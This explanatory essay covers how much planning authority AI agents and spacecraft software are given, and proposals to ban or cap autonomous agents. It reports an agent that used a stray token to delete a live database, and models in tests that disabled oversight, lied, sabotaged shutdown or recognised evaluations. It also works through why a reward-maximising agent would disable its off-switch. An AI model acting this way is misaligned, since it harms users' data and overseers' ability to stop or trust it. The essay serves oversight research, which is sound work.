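# Why developers and militaries hesitate to let AI agents plan and act on their own, and where they have allowed it

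## What planning authority is and why people hesitate to give it to AI

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools or machines, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An agent may search files, write and run code, log in to outside services or steer a vehicle. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach the goal and revising that sequence as results come in. Planning authority is permission to plan and act without a person approving each step. Software developers and armed forces often give agents less of this authority than the agents are capable of using.

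*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) sets out a computer science definition in which a planning problem consists of a domain (the facts that can vary and the actions available), a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a list of actions that, in order, turns the starting state into the goal state.

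Suppose a company tells an agent to move its files to a new server. Every file starts on the old server, and the goal is for staff to be able to open all of them from the new one. Copying a folder requires enough free disk space (a precondition) and creates a second copy (an effect). Deleting a folder frees space and removes a copy. A sensible plan is to copy everything, check the copies against the originals, point staff to the new server, and delete the old files last, if at all.

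Halfway through, the new disk fills up. A simple script would stop here, but many agents plan with feedback. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent drafts a plan, takes one action, observes the result, revises the plan and acts again. So the agent might compress some folders, ask for a bigger disk, or delete something that looks like junk. All three lead towards the goal, but the instruction mentioned none of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions like this give agents more discretion over how they do a task. Planning is open-ended when nobody has fixed either the steps or the means in advance, and most of the usefulness of agents, as well as most of the worry about them, comes from this kind of planning.

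### Five powers, delegated one at a time

It is tempting to treat autonomy as a single quantity that a machine has more or less of. In practice a company can hand over at least five separate powers:

1. Proposing a plan. The agent writes out how it would move the files and a person decides. Software that stops here is decision support.
2. Choosing among plans. The agent settles on copying overnight instead of shutting the office for a day.
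3. Executing. The agent runs the commands.
4. Replanning. The disk fills up, and the agent changes the steps and carries on.
5. Changing the goal or the limits. The agent drops half the files from the job, or gives itself access to a machine outside it.

The security paper *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly distinguishes the authority needed to recommend a firewall change from the authority needed to deploy it. It adds that accountable people must settle in advance which decisions nobody may delegate. An agent's capability does not determine which decisions those are. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), one of several attempts to name grades of autonomy, treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability. A developer can limit even a very strong model to making proposals.

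Replanning is the power people most easily give away without noticing. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a credential problem in a staging environment, a test area where mistakes should do no harm. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, which took nine seconds. The volume held the live customer database, and Railway's setup kept the backups close enough to it that they were deleted too.

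PocketOS had asked for work in a test area, and nobody there had approved a plan that touched live data. Its founder, Jer Crane, had put explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but those rules were instructions to the agent, and the token worked whether or not the agent followed them. PocketOS had fewer operating limits than it thought, in the strict sense of fixed bounds on what an agent may do that the agent cannot change itself.

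### Where the person stands

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an AI system's actions. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans *out* of the loop, no person approves or supervises the action. "Human in the loop" has several origins, however. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training material. Two organisations that both promise a human in the loop may therefore mean quite different jobs.

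Agent designers turn these positions into approval patterns, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common ones. The agent can ask for approval before every potentially consequential action. It can act first and show its results for review before it commits them or continues. Or it can work without approval until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then call a person. The paper treats the choice as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

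Each pattern has a different weakness. An agent that asks before every copy in a large file move may ask thousands of times, and people then stop reading what they approve (approval fatigue). Reviewing actions afterwards works well for copying files but is nearly useless for deleting them. The warning-sign pattern works only if someone has listed the right signs beforehand. If the sign is the agent's low confidence, the agent must also be unsure when it is wrong.

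Having a person present therefore does little by itself to ensure control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that intervention requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation can keep the formal power to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. The same paper acknowledges that people need not approve every action to keep control, since bounded permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide part of it.

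### Three ways to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, uses "loss of control" only for severe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A broader definition is more useful for everyday decisions about delegation. Under it, people lose control when they can no longer reliably correct or stop a system, whether because of how it behaves, how fast it acts, or how much they depend on it.

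A system may resist correction, which researchers call active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes this as qualitatively harder to recover from than unpredictability alone. In theory, a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to seek resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference because they help with almost any goal. In one laboratory case in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. That instruction more or less invites the behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence that models can do this than that they will.

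Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This label rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The evidence is weak mainly because the test settings were artificial. The studies include models only up to mid-2025, so the judgment does not cover the stronger models that followed.

An AI agent can act too quickly for a person to stop it, even if it doesn't resist. Nothing suggests that the PocketOS agent would have disobeyed an order to stop, but a supervisor with a stop button would have had only nine seconds to notice the agent's command, understand it and react.

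People can also lose control passively, by no longer checking what the agent does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes this to unwarranted trust in the agent and to decisions too complex or too numerous for anyone to oversee. The unwarranted trust comes from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Annotation is a low-stakes task, and the report notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

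Relying on AI also weakens the skills people need to check its work. Mitchell and colleagues discuss what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more the machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. One clinical study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fits this pattern. Three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

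### Why people hold back

The most obvious reason people hesitate is that agents make mistakes, and these can take effect without anyone checking them first, whereas a person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it. Long tasks make this worse. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and no step can repair an earlier one, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this because they observe results and fix errors, but they can't fix errors that are irreversible.

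People also hesitate because an agent may pursue goals that differ from those it was given. Employers face a version of this, called the principal-agent problem, when a worker's motives differ from those of the person who assigned the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They worry more about objectives that developers specify badly, and about reward hacking, where a system scores well on the stated measure by exploiting a loophole in it. Developers also can't determine an agent's aims by examining its inner workings, because current techniques for explaining models are unreliable.

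The remaining option is testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues are more doubtful that models have this kind of awareness, because the studies they reviewed could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. This dispute matters less to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent, because a test is unreliable if the model behaves differently whenever a prompt resembles a test, whatever the mechanism.

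The speed of AI agents also makes oversight a staffing problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, a limit managers call the span of control. Continuous monitoring takes more resources than periodic or alert-triggered checks, but those checks leave gaps in oversight.

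How much these concerns matter depends on whether the damage is permanent. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email rather than drafting it, or deleting a database rather than flagging an entry in it. Whether an action is reversible is partly a design choice. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the programming interface, which the agent used in the PocketOS incident, took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface after the incident.

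When something does go wrong, it is also hard to establish whose fault it was. According to Information Age, Crane blamed the industry, saying "systemic failures" were inevitable while firms connect agents to live systems without checking that the connections are safe. Abdelwahab answered that the interface had done what it always did with a valid token, and that the agent had bypassed protections Railway already offered. Responsibility was also unclear in a Swedish case from October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's account of an agent that erased a finished season of a competition show from a production server. The backup failed, and the editors had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor".

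The same blurring occurs in military chains of command. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how operators go from making decisions to supervising as a system gains autonomy. With still more autonomy, human authority shifts to the people who design and authorise the system. Responsibility then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to tell who made a decision.

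### Why they delegate anyway

However, an agent that waits for a person's approval can only work at that person's pace, and someone has to pay that person, which cancels much of the reason for having the agent. Sometimes no person is available. A spacecraft out of radio contact, or a drone whose link an enemy has jammed, must act on its own or do nothing.

In some tasks, human intervention makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets launching from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual instructs the pilot to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor closely, a role usually called "on the loop". Kahn is right that, more broadly,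 a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. But the jet's computer performs one narrow task that engineers programmed in advance. It does no open-ended planning, so its record is weak evidence about an agent that chooses how to reach its goal.

Competition also pushes firms to give AI planning authority, even where nobody has shown that it does better than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firms which refuse to rely on AI will fall behind those that do, and that people lose control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves some time or money. If that is right, no one ever explicitly decides whether an agent should have planning authority. For example, a company lets an agent run tests unasked, then lets it fix the problems they reveal, and some months later finds that it has delegated four of the five powers.

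How much planning authority an agent has in a particular case depends on four things: who sets the goal, who approves the plan (including the one the agent switches to if the first fails), who can stop the agent in the time available, and whether anyone can undo the result. At PocketOS, the company set the goal, but nobody approved the plan that did the damage or had a realistic chance of stopping it. Railway restored the data, using its own disaster backups.

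## Proposals to forbid or limit fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think certain agents would be unsafe under any combination of approvals and stop buttons, and that nobody should build those agents yet. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued this in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", a 2024 article in *Science*. Others would ban a different set of agents, or allow them under a fixed limit on autonomy.

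### The argument against long-term planning agents

The *Science* article concerns "long-term planning agents", algorithms that make plans and rank them by how much each is predicted to advance a given goal over a long period. The central example is a reinforcement learning agent, which developers train by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the argument in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy.

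Cohen reduces the argument to two premises. A very advanced agent of this kind would be extremely good at maximising its reward, and truly maximising reward requires removing anything that might interrupt it. People who can switch the agent off might interrupt its reward, so it would probably try to get them out of the way, whatever its task. If it was more capable than they were, it might succeed.

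In an earlier paper, Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue more carefully for the same conclusion. They assume an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, seeks information when it is worth the effort, and learns about its goal only through a reward signal. The agent could hypothesize that reward comes from doing the task, or that it comes from anything that makes the signal high, including tampering with it. If the agent can't rule out the second hypothesis in advance and would lose little by experimenting, it has a reason to try tampering. Once it controls the signal, it can gain only by lowering the chance of interruption. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent can always use more energy to reduce it further. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect, provided that the agent has some way of taking over.

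A calculation with illustrative numbers, which do not come from the article, shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, but at the start of each step there is a 1% chance that someone stops it for good. Its expected total over N steps is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴺ points, or 99 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ). That is about 9.5 points over 10 steps and about 99 over 1,000.

If the agent spends its first two steps disabling the stop, it earns nothing during those steps. For simplicity, we assume nobody stops it then either. In the short task it ends up with 8 points, about 1.5 fewer than if it had left the stop alone. In the long task it gets 998, a gain of about 900. Counting the risk of being stopped during the first two steps reduces that gain to about 880. The agent has the same goal in both tasks, but disabling the stop earns it more points only when the task is longer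 than about 20 steps.

This result holds only if the agent maximises points, can disable the stop, and loses no points for doing so. In the long task, a penalty of more than about 900 points would reverse the result, or more than about 1,800 if overseers catch only half of all attempts. No penalty deters an agent that has taken control of its own score.

Testing can't reliably identify such an agent. Giving it a real opportunity to escape is too dangerous, because it might escape. A fake opportunity works only if the agent can't tell it is fake, and current models sometimes can. An agent that recognizes the test has a strong reason to behave well until its developers release it. Cohen expects that such tests could work for years and produce hundreds of reassuring papers, none of which would apply to the first agent that recognizes a test.

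CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the article's conclusion: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). The article also proposes strict controls on the resources needed to build them. "Sufficiently capable" here means able to escape human control. Nobody can measure this directly, so Cohen suggests proxies, such as a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computing power needed to produce them. Developers could still build systems below the threshold and systems that purely imitate people.

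Cohen admits that an agent can meet the definition without being dangerous. Some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", although nobody knows how to build one and verify that it is safe. Cohen would relax the ban once somebody does.

### Do today's agents fit the assumptions?

Today's language-model agents fit them only in part. Much of their ability comes from learning to predict human text. In 2024 Cohen said chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". Developers now commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. If this training turned models into the maximisers the argument describes, self-preserving and power-seeking answers should become more common as it continued.

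*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether more reinforcement learning makes a model more power-seeking. It used 16 publicly released copies of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. Each copy answered the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether each answer showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25% after the initial fine-tuning, 38% after training on preferences, 46% at its peak early in reinforcement learning and 12% at the end, so more reinforcement learning did not consistently increase power-seeking. These figures are rough, because two judge models agreed on only 69% of the labels on average and 55% at the peak. The test also measured what a small model wrote, not what an agent did.

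*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a better test of behaviour, in which ten models did realistic office and engineering tasks, each with an official route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to preserve a training run before a cost control ended it. It could save the run's progress and request an extension, or tamper with the shutdown control. The models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 test runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

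An agent would behave roughly this way if it took a shortcut because the shortcut was useful, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the behavior need not reflect strategic planning against people. The low overall rate is only mildly reassuring, because the tasks were short, closer to the 10-step case than the 1,000-step one, and disabling a stop often isn't worth the effort in a short task.

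Whether the agent can remove the stop depends on its permissions, which is why the stray access token at PocketOS matters. The assumption that it would not be penalised for doing so looks weaker for current models, because developers can train against such behaviour and clear instructions seem to help. Earlier experiments found high rates of shutdown sabotage in a simple maths task, but follow-up work traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording. Cohen's argument concerns agents well beyond these, so the findings do not refute it. The case for a ban therefore rests mostly on theory, and philosophers dispute how directly power-seeking follows from having a goal.

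### Two other places to draw the line

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) focuses less on the length of an agent's plan than on who controls the program. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches that a developer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. The paper opposes only the fifth level, which it defines as writing and executing new code "beyond predefined constraints".

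Mitchell and colleagues object to fully autonomous agents because developers of less autonomous ones decide which functions exist and can, for instance, block all communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such limits that nobody foresaw. They examined how handing over more control to agents affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, such as assistance and efficiency, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. They conclude that risk rises as users give up control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

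The paper argues from a survey of research and product marketing and doesn't measure harm at each level of autonomy. It therefore supports the general trend of risk rising with autonomy better than any particular cut-off. The cut-off is also ambiguous. The paper's scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. Under its stricter definition of full autonomy, a coding agent confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment) would be acceptable. The stricter definition is easier to defend, but it makes the position much milder, since the position then amounts to a requirement that operating limits hold.

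*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy by who sets the goal. It uses a borrowed three-level scale on which a system first achieves the objectives people set, then adapts to changes in its environment, and finally develops its own objectives. The paper defines full autonomy as the third level without "responsible human oversight".

They offer 12 arguments. The gravest is that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. Seven more concern bad values and conduct: models learn prejudice and deception from human data, exploit loopholes in their rewards, evade controls, and give reasoning that omits what drove their answers. The remaining four are security holes, job losses, blind trust and a sharp rise in reported AI incidents since early 2023. Two of these four have little bearing on systems that set their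 own goals. Automation can cost jobs at any of the three levels, and the incident count comes from news coverage in a period when ChatGPT had just brought AI to a mass public.

Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. They respond to the claim that people are a bottleneck to progress by arguing that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their autonomy. Some researchers propose making AI friendly from the start or relying on safety protocols, but Adewumi and colleagues reply that developers already attempt both and models still misbehave. Others hope that agents will learn to cooperate with human aims, but the group argues that an agent that can change its goals may also drop the goal of cooperating.

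The other two counterarguments are more philosophical. On a Kantian view, a truly autonomous agent must act ethically. Adewumi and colleagues answer that humans, the model for such autonomy, keep starting wars. Some philosophers hold that full autonomy is impossible because no rational system would change its final goal. Adewumi and colleagues reply that reconsidering one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence, and that leading models have already departed from their assigned goals in tests.

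The danger Cohen describes doesn't depend on who is right about that. The agent in the worked example keeps the goal its developers gave it throughout, and disables the stop because of that goal. A ban on systems that set their own objectives would not cover it. Adewumi and colleagues also differ from Cohen in rejecting any time limit on their position. They leave it to developers and others in each field to decide what responsible oversight means, which would make the rule hard to enforce.

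### Limits short of a ban

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, grades agents by what remains for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
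| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and has only an emergency off-switch |

The paper takes one agent through all five levels of autonomy to show that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The agent keeps the same model, tools and computer, and the user makes the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user chooses what to read and the agent summarises it. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan and revises it after the user objects. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. A weak agent can also run at level 5 if the task is simple enough.

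None of this shows that an agent's level of autonomy predicts the harm it causes. According to the paper, an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that can earn it without approval. Users who approve actions without paying attention can also let a misaligned agent gain more autonomy than anyone intended.

Feng and co-authors propose autonomy certificates to make the choice of autonomy level binding. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a document with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. It resembles a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The outside body would run private tests and, if the results supported the claim, issue a certificate stating the highest level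 at which the agent may operate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. The certificate would cover one set of tools in one environment, and any change to either would require a renewal.

Evaluators would measure the level by first running the agent with no help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it passed a set score. This method is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. An agent might need help because its developer built it to ask or because it isn't good enough to finish alone, and evaluators couldn't tell which from the score. The renewal rule also has a practical weakness. The token at PocketOS changed the agent's powers in the middle of a task, so a certificate for the test area would have stopped applying without anyone knowing.

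*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes capping the number of actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions only after good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would file a list of permitted actions, the cap and the evidence, and an agent that reached the cap would have to consult a person or shut down.

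In the worked example, a 10-step cap would make disabling the stop not worthwhile for the agent, but only if its goal also ended at the cap. If the goal extends past the cap, the agent has a reason to remove the cap too. Osogami suggests building the cap into the agent's objective, which would help if developers could do so reliably. The proposal also assumes that each permitted action is harmless in normal conditions and that danger comes from long combinations of actions, but at PocketOS a single deletion caused the damage.

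### Objections and replies

It is hard to say which agents any of these bans would cover. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rates several products already on the market at levels 4 and 5 of Feng's scale. Even a definition based on goals leaves unclear cases. An agent with conflicting aims may need to adjust its priorities within bounds, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) warns that the line between this and full autonomy "might be a very fine one to draw".

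Cohen concedes that a ban would cover some harmless systems, at least until research can better distinguish them from dangerous ones. Banning them is reasonable if the alternative is a serious chance of extinction, but someone who thinks that chance is tiny will find the ban much too broad.

Useful agents already do some of what these proposals would forbid or limit. Coding agents, for example, routinely write and run their own code. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, which operate web pages, gave users little or no way to intervene between the request and the result. HubSpot's business agents required approval by default, but those that started automatically could run in the background without it. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had no documented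 way, though they may have had an undocumented one.

Wide use makes a broad ban look unrealistic, though it doesn't show that these products are safe. Cohen's version of a ban would not apply to them unless they became capable of escaping control. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to Mitchell and colleagues that the question is no longer quite whether to build agents. It favours agents that act within a delegated scope, carry authenticated credentials and owe a duty of loyalty to their users. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a delegated scope that the agent cannot exceed is a predefined constraint.

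A ban would also forgo benefits. Feng and co-authors point out that if the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions may make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues therefore go too far when they say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy that semi-autonomous systems lack. Feng and co-authors also think careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment where actions can't affect the outside world.

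Cohen has a similar design, in which the agent works with a person in a sealed room and values only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing from influencing the world afterwards. In effect, it stays in the short version of the worked example. Cohen admits that such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency, which rules out much of what companies want agents for.

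Rivals may ignore such limits and build dangerous agents anyway, leaving careful developers behind. To limit development in other countries, Cohen proposes treaties with verification or restrictions on access to the necessary resources, with export controls on hardware where diplomacy looks unreliable. Osogami would hold developers and deployers legally liable, but concedes that liability cannot stop malicious actors from finding technical loopholes.

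Inspectors could at least measure computing power. The EU's AI Act already uses it, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't ban these models but imposes obligations such as technical documentation. But Osogami points out that much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it does while working, not during training. A rival could stay under a training limit and still get a more capable planner by letting a permitted model search for longer.

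## Spacecraft that plan their own actions

Space agencies let software plan spacecraft actions long before anyone proposed banning the practice, because people on Earth cannot steer a distant spacecraft in real time. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, and a radio signal takes about 12 minutes to cross that distance. If a rover were heading for a boulder, a driver on Earth would see it about 12 minutes later, and a command to stop would take another 12 minutes to arrive.

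Operators usually control a spacecraft by sending it a list of commands in advance, each with a fixed time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) note in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this takes a large, highly skilled team, which has to write the commands without knowing the exact conditions on the spacecraft. The alternative is to send goals and let the spacecraft work out the commands.

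### Remote Agent, 1999

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the year before to test new technologies. Doug Bernard, who managed Remote Agent at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explained in JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* that people would tell the program what to achieve, and it would work out the steps and execute them itself. People kept the power to set goals and gave the program the other four: proposing, choosing, executing and replanning.

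*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three main parts of Remote Agent. A planner and scheduler turned goals into a timetable of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them. A diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out what had gone wrong when the spacecraft didn't respond as expected.

One goal was to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position. The planner's model of the spacecraft was a set of rules about what each activity required. These requirements are preconditions, like the free disk space in the file-moving example. Finding the position required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable ones from the navigation software and scheduled a task to photograph them. Another rule required the camera to point at an asteroid while photographing it. If the probe would be facing elsewhere, the planner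 added a turn beforehand. The executive then sent the camera commands one at a time and checked that the camera stayed on.

Livingstone compared the commands with the sensor readings and searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that would explain both. In one simulated failure, it could determine that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut, but not which one. It recommended a different steering mode that would work in either case. When no repair was possible, the executive put the probe in a safe state and requested a new plan, which took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

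The planner chose the steps, but it could use only the devices and actions in its model, unlike a coding agent that can look for new tools.

### Why managers were wary

Mission operators were least comfortable with the planner because it could produce command sequences that nobody had tested. Bernard and colleagues answered that spacecraft already adjust their orientation and respond to faults on their own, and that Remote Agent's behaviour was not different in kind. That comparison understates the problem, because a planner can produce far more sequences than a typical fault response, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic test machines.

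The team therefore planned to hand over control in stages. In a 12-hour trial, Remote Agent would carry out a plan made on Earth, without running the engine. If that went well, a six-day trial with onboard planning would follow. The team also ran a copy of the planner on the ground so that operators could see what to expect.

Operators could take back control at any time. All of Remote Agent's messages to the rest of the spacecraft passed through a separate program, which could cut the agent off after a single command from Earth or from the probe's fault protection. Nayak and colleagues credit this arrangement with helping to convince the mission's managers. Unlike the written safety rules at PocketOS, the cutoff did not depend on the agent following instructions.

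The team couldn't keep to the planned stages because of the mission's schedule. In March 1999 managers limited engine use to about 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July, and the team cut the six-day trial to two days. The team then lost a week to an unrelated fault in early May, and managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial. Nayak and colleagues call this strong evidence of confidence in the software, but a shortage of time explains the decision at least as well.

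The two-day trial began on 17 May. Almost at once, the team saw that the planner was searching for a plan differently than it had in rehearsal on Earth. The plan was correct, and engineers later found that the probe's file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on the ground. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort at the planner's behaviour was "a surprising mirror" of their critics' objections. Remote Agent went on to replan around a simulated camera fault, photograph asteroids while out of contact with Earth, and start the engine.

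### The fault that testing missed

At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, engineers realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The probe was in no apparent danger and the program was still running, but the plan had stopped advancing. The engineers sent low-level commands to find out more and then ended the trial.

They traced the fault to the executive, which ran several threads, or strands of a program that work at the same time:

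1. Two of the threads had to coordinate, each waiting at times for an event from the other.
2. Programmers normally protect such exchanges with a "critical section", a stretch of code that one thread must finish before the other can interfere. Here they had left it out.
3. The result therefore depended on which thread got there first, which programmers call a race condition.
4. On 18 May the wrong thread won, and each thread ended up waiting for the other (a deadlock).
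5. The executive never reached the command to turn off the engine.

In a typical bug of this kind, one thread checks for a message, finds none and prepares to wait for one. If the other thread sends the message after the check but before the wait begins, the first thread misses it, and both threads wait forever, the first for the message and the second for a reply.

In ground tests, the same race had occurred thousands of times without causing a failure. If the team had seen 3,000 independent races and no failures, it could be 95% confident that the chance of failure was below about 0.1% per race. That estimate would apply in flight only if timing on the spacecraft matched timing on the ground, which more ground tests can't establish. Bernard and colleagues had mainly tested the models of the spacecraft, not the general-purpose code that used them. They concluded that engineers should check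 such code with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program can't reach a given state.

The planner was hard to test because a fault could force a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day trial. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of possible starting moments. Earlier tests had assumed that the spacecraft's turns took at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take over an hour.

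The team wrote a fix for the deadlock within a day, but managers refused to send it because it had not had enough testing. They would rather keep a known bug that seemed unlikely to recur than add new code that might contain an unknown one. On 21 May Remote Agent ran a new six-hour trial without the fix. A lost message caused it to misjudge the engine's state, but the error turned out to be harmless, and Remote Agent completed the remaining demonstrations.

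JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported a complete success. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities such as replanning after a failure, so the software could meet all of them even though it froze on its second day. The experiment proved that onboard planning was possible, but it lasted only a few days, which was too short to prove the planning reliable.

### Onboard planning in regular use

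Evidence of reliability came later, from other software. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list a planner called CASPER that ran on the Earth Observing One satellite for over 12 years, ending in 2017, and on a small satellite called IPEX for 14 months. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA also tested an improved Livingstone on Earth Observing One.

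The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, was a much more valuable and complicated machine to entrust to a planner. For more than two years it followed fixed schedules. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that operators had to leave generous margins in these schedules in case an activity ran long or a motor needed extra heating. On the earlier Curiosity rover, activities took an average of 28% less time than allotted, and much of the spare time and energy went to waste.

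On 5 October 2023 JPL switched Perseverance to software called On Board Planner. Operators still choose the activities, their priorities, the hours when each may happen and how far the battery may drain. The software decides when each activity starts, when to warm up the motors and when the rover sleeps. If a drive ends early, for example, the rover can sleep sooner and save energy.

On Board Planner is simpler in one respect than Remote Agent's planner, which could undo earlier choices and try again but sometimes ran out of time doing so in tests. On Board Planner places activities in order of priority and never rearranges them, so it may miss the best schedule. JPL accepted this limitation to make the software more predictable. The planner is designed to finish within a minute, and Reich and Chien describe a proof that it always finishes.

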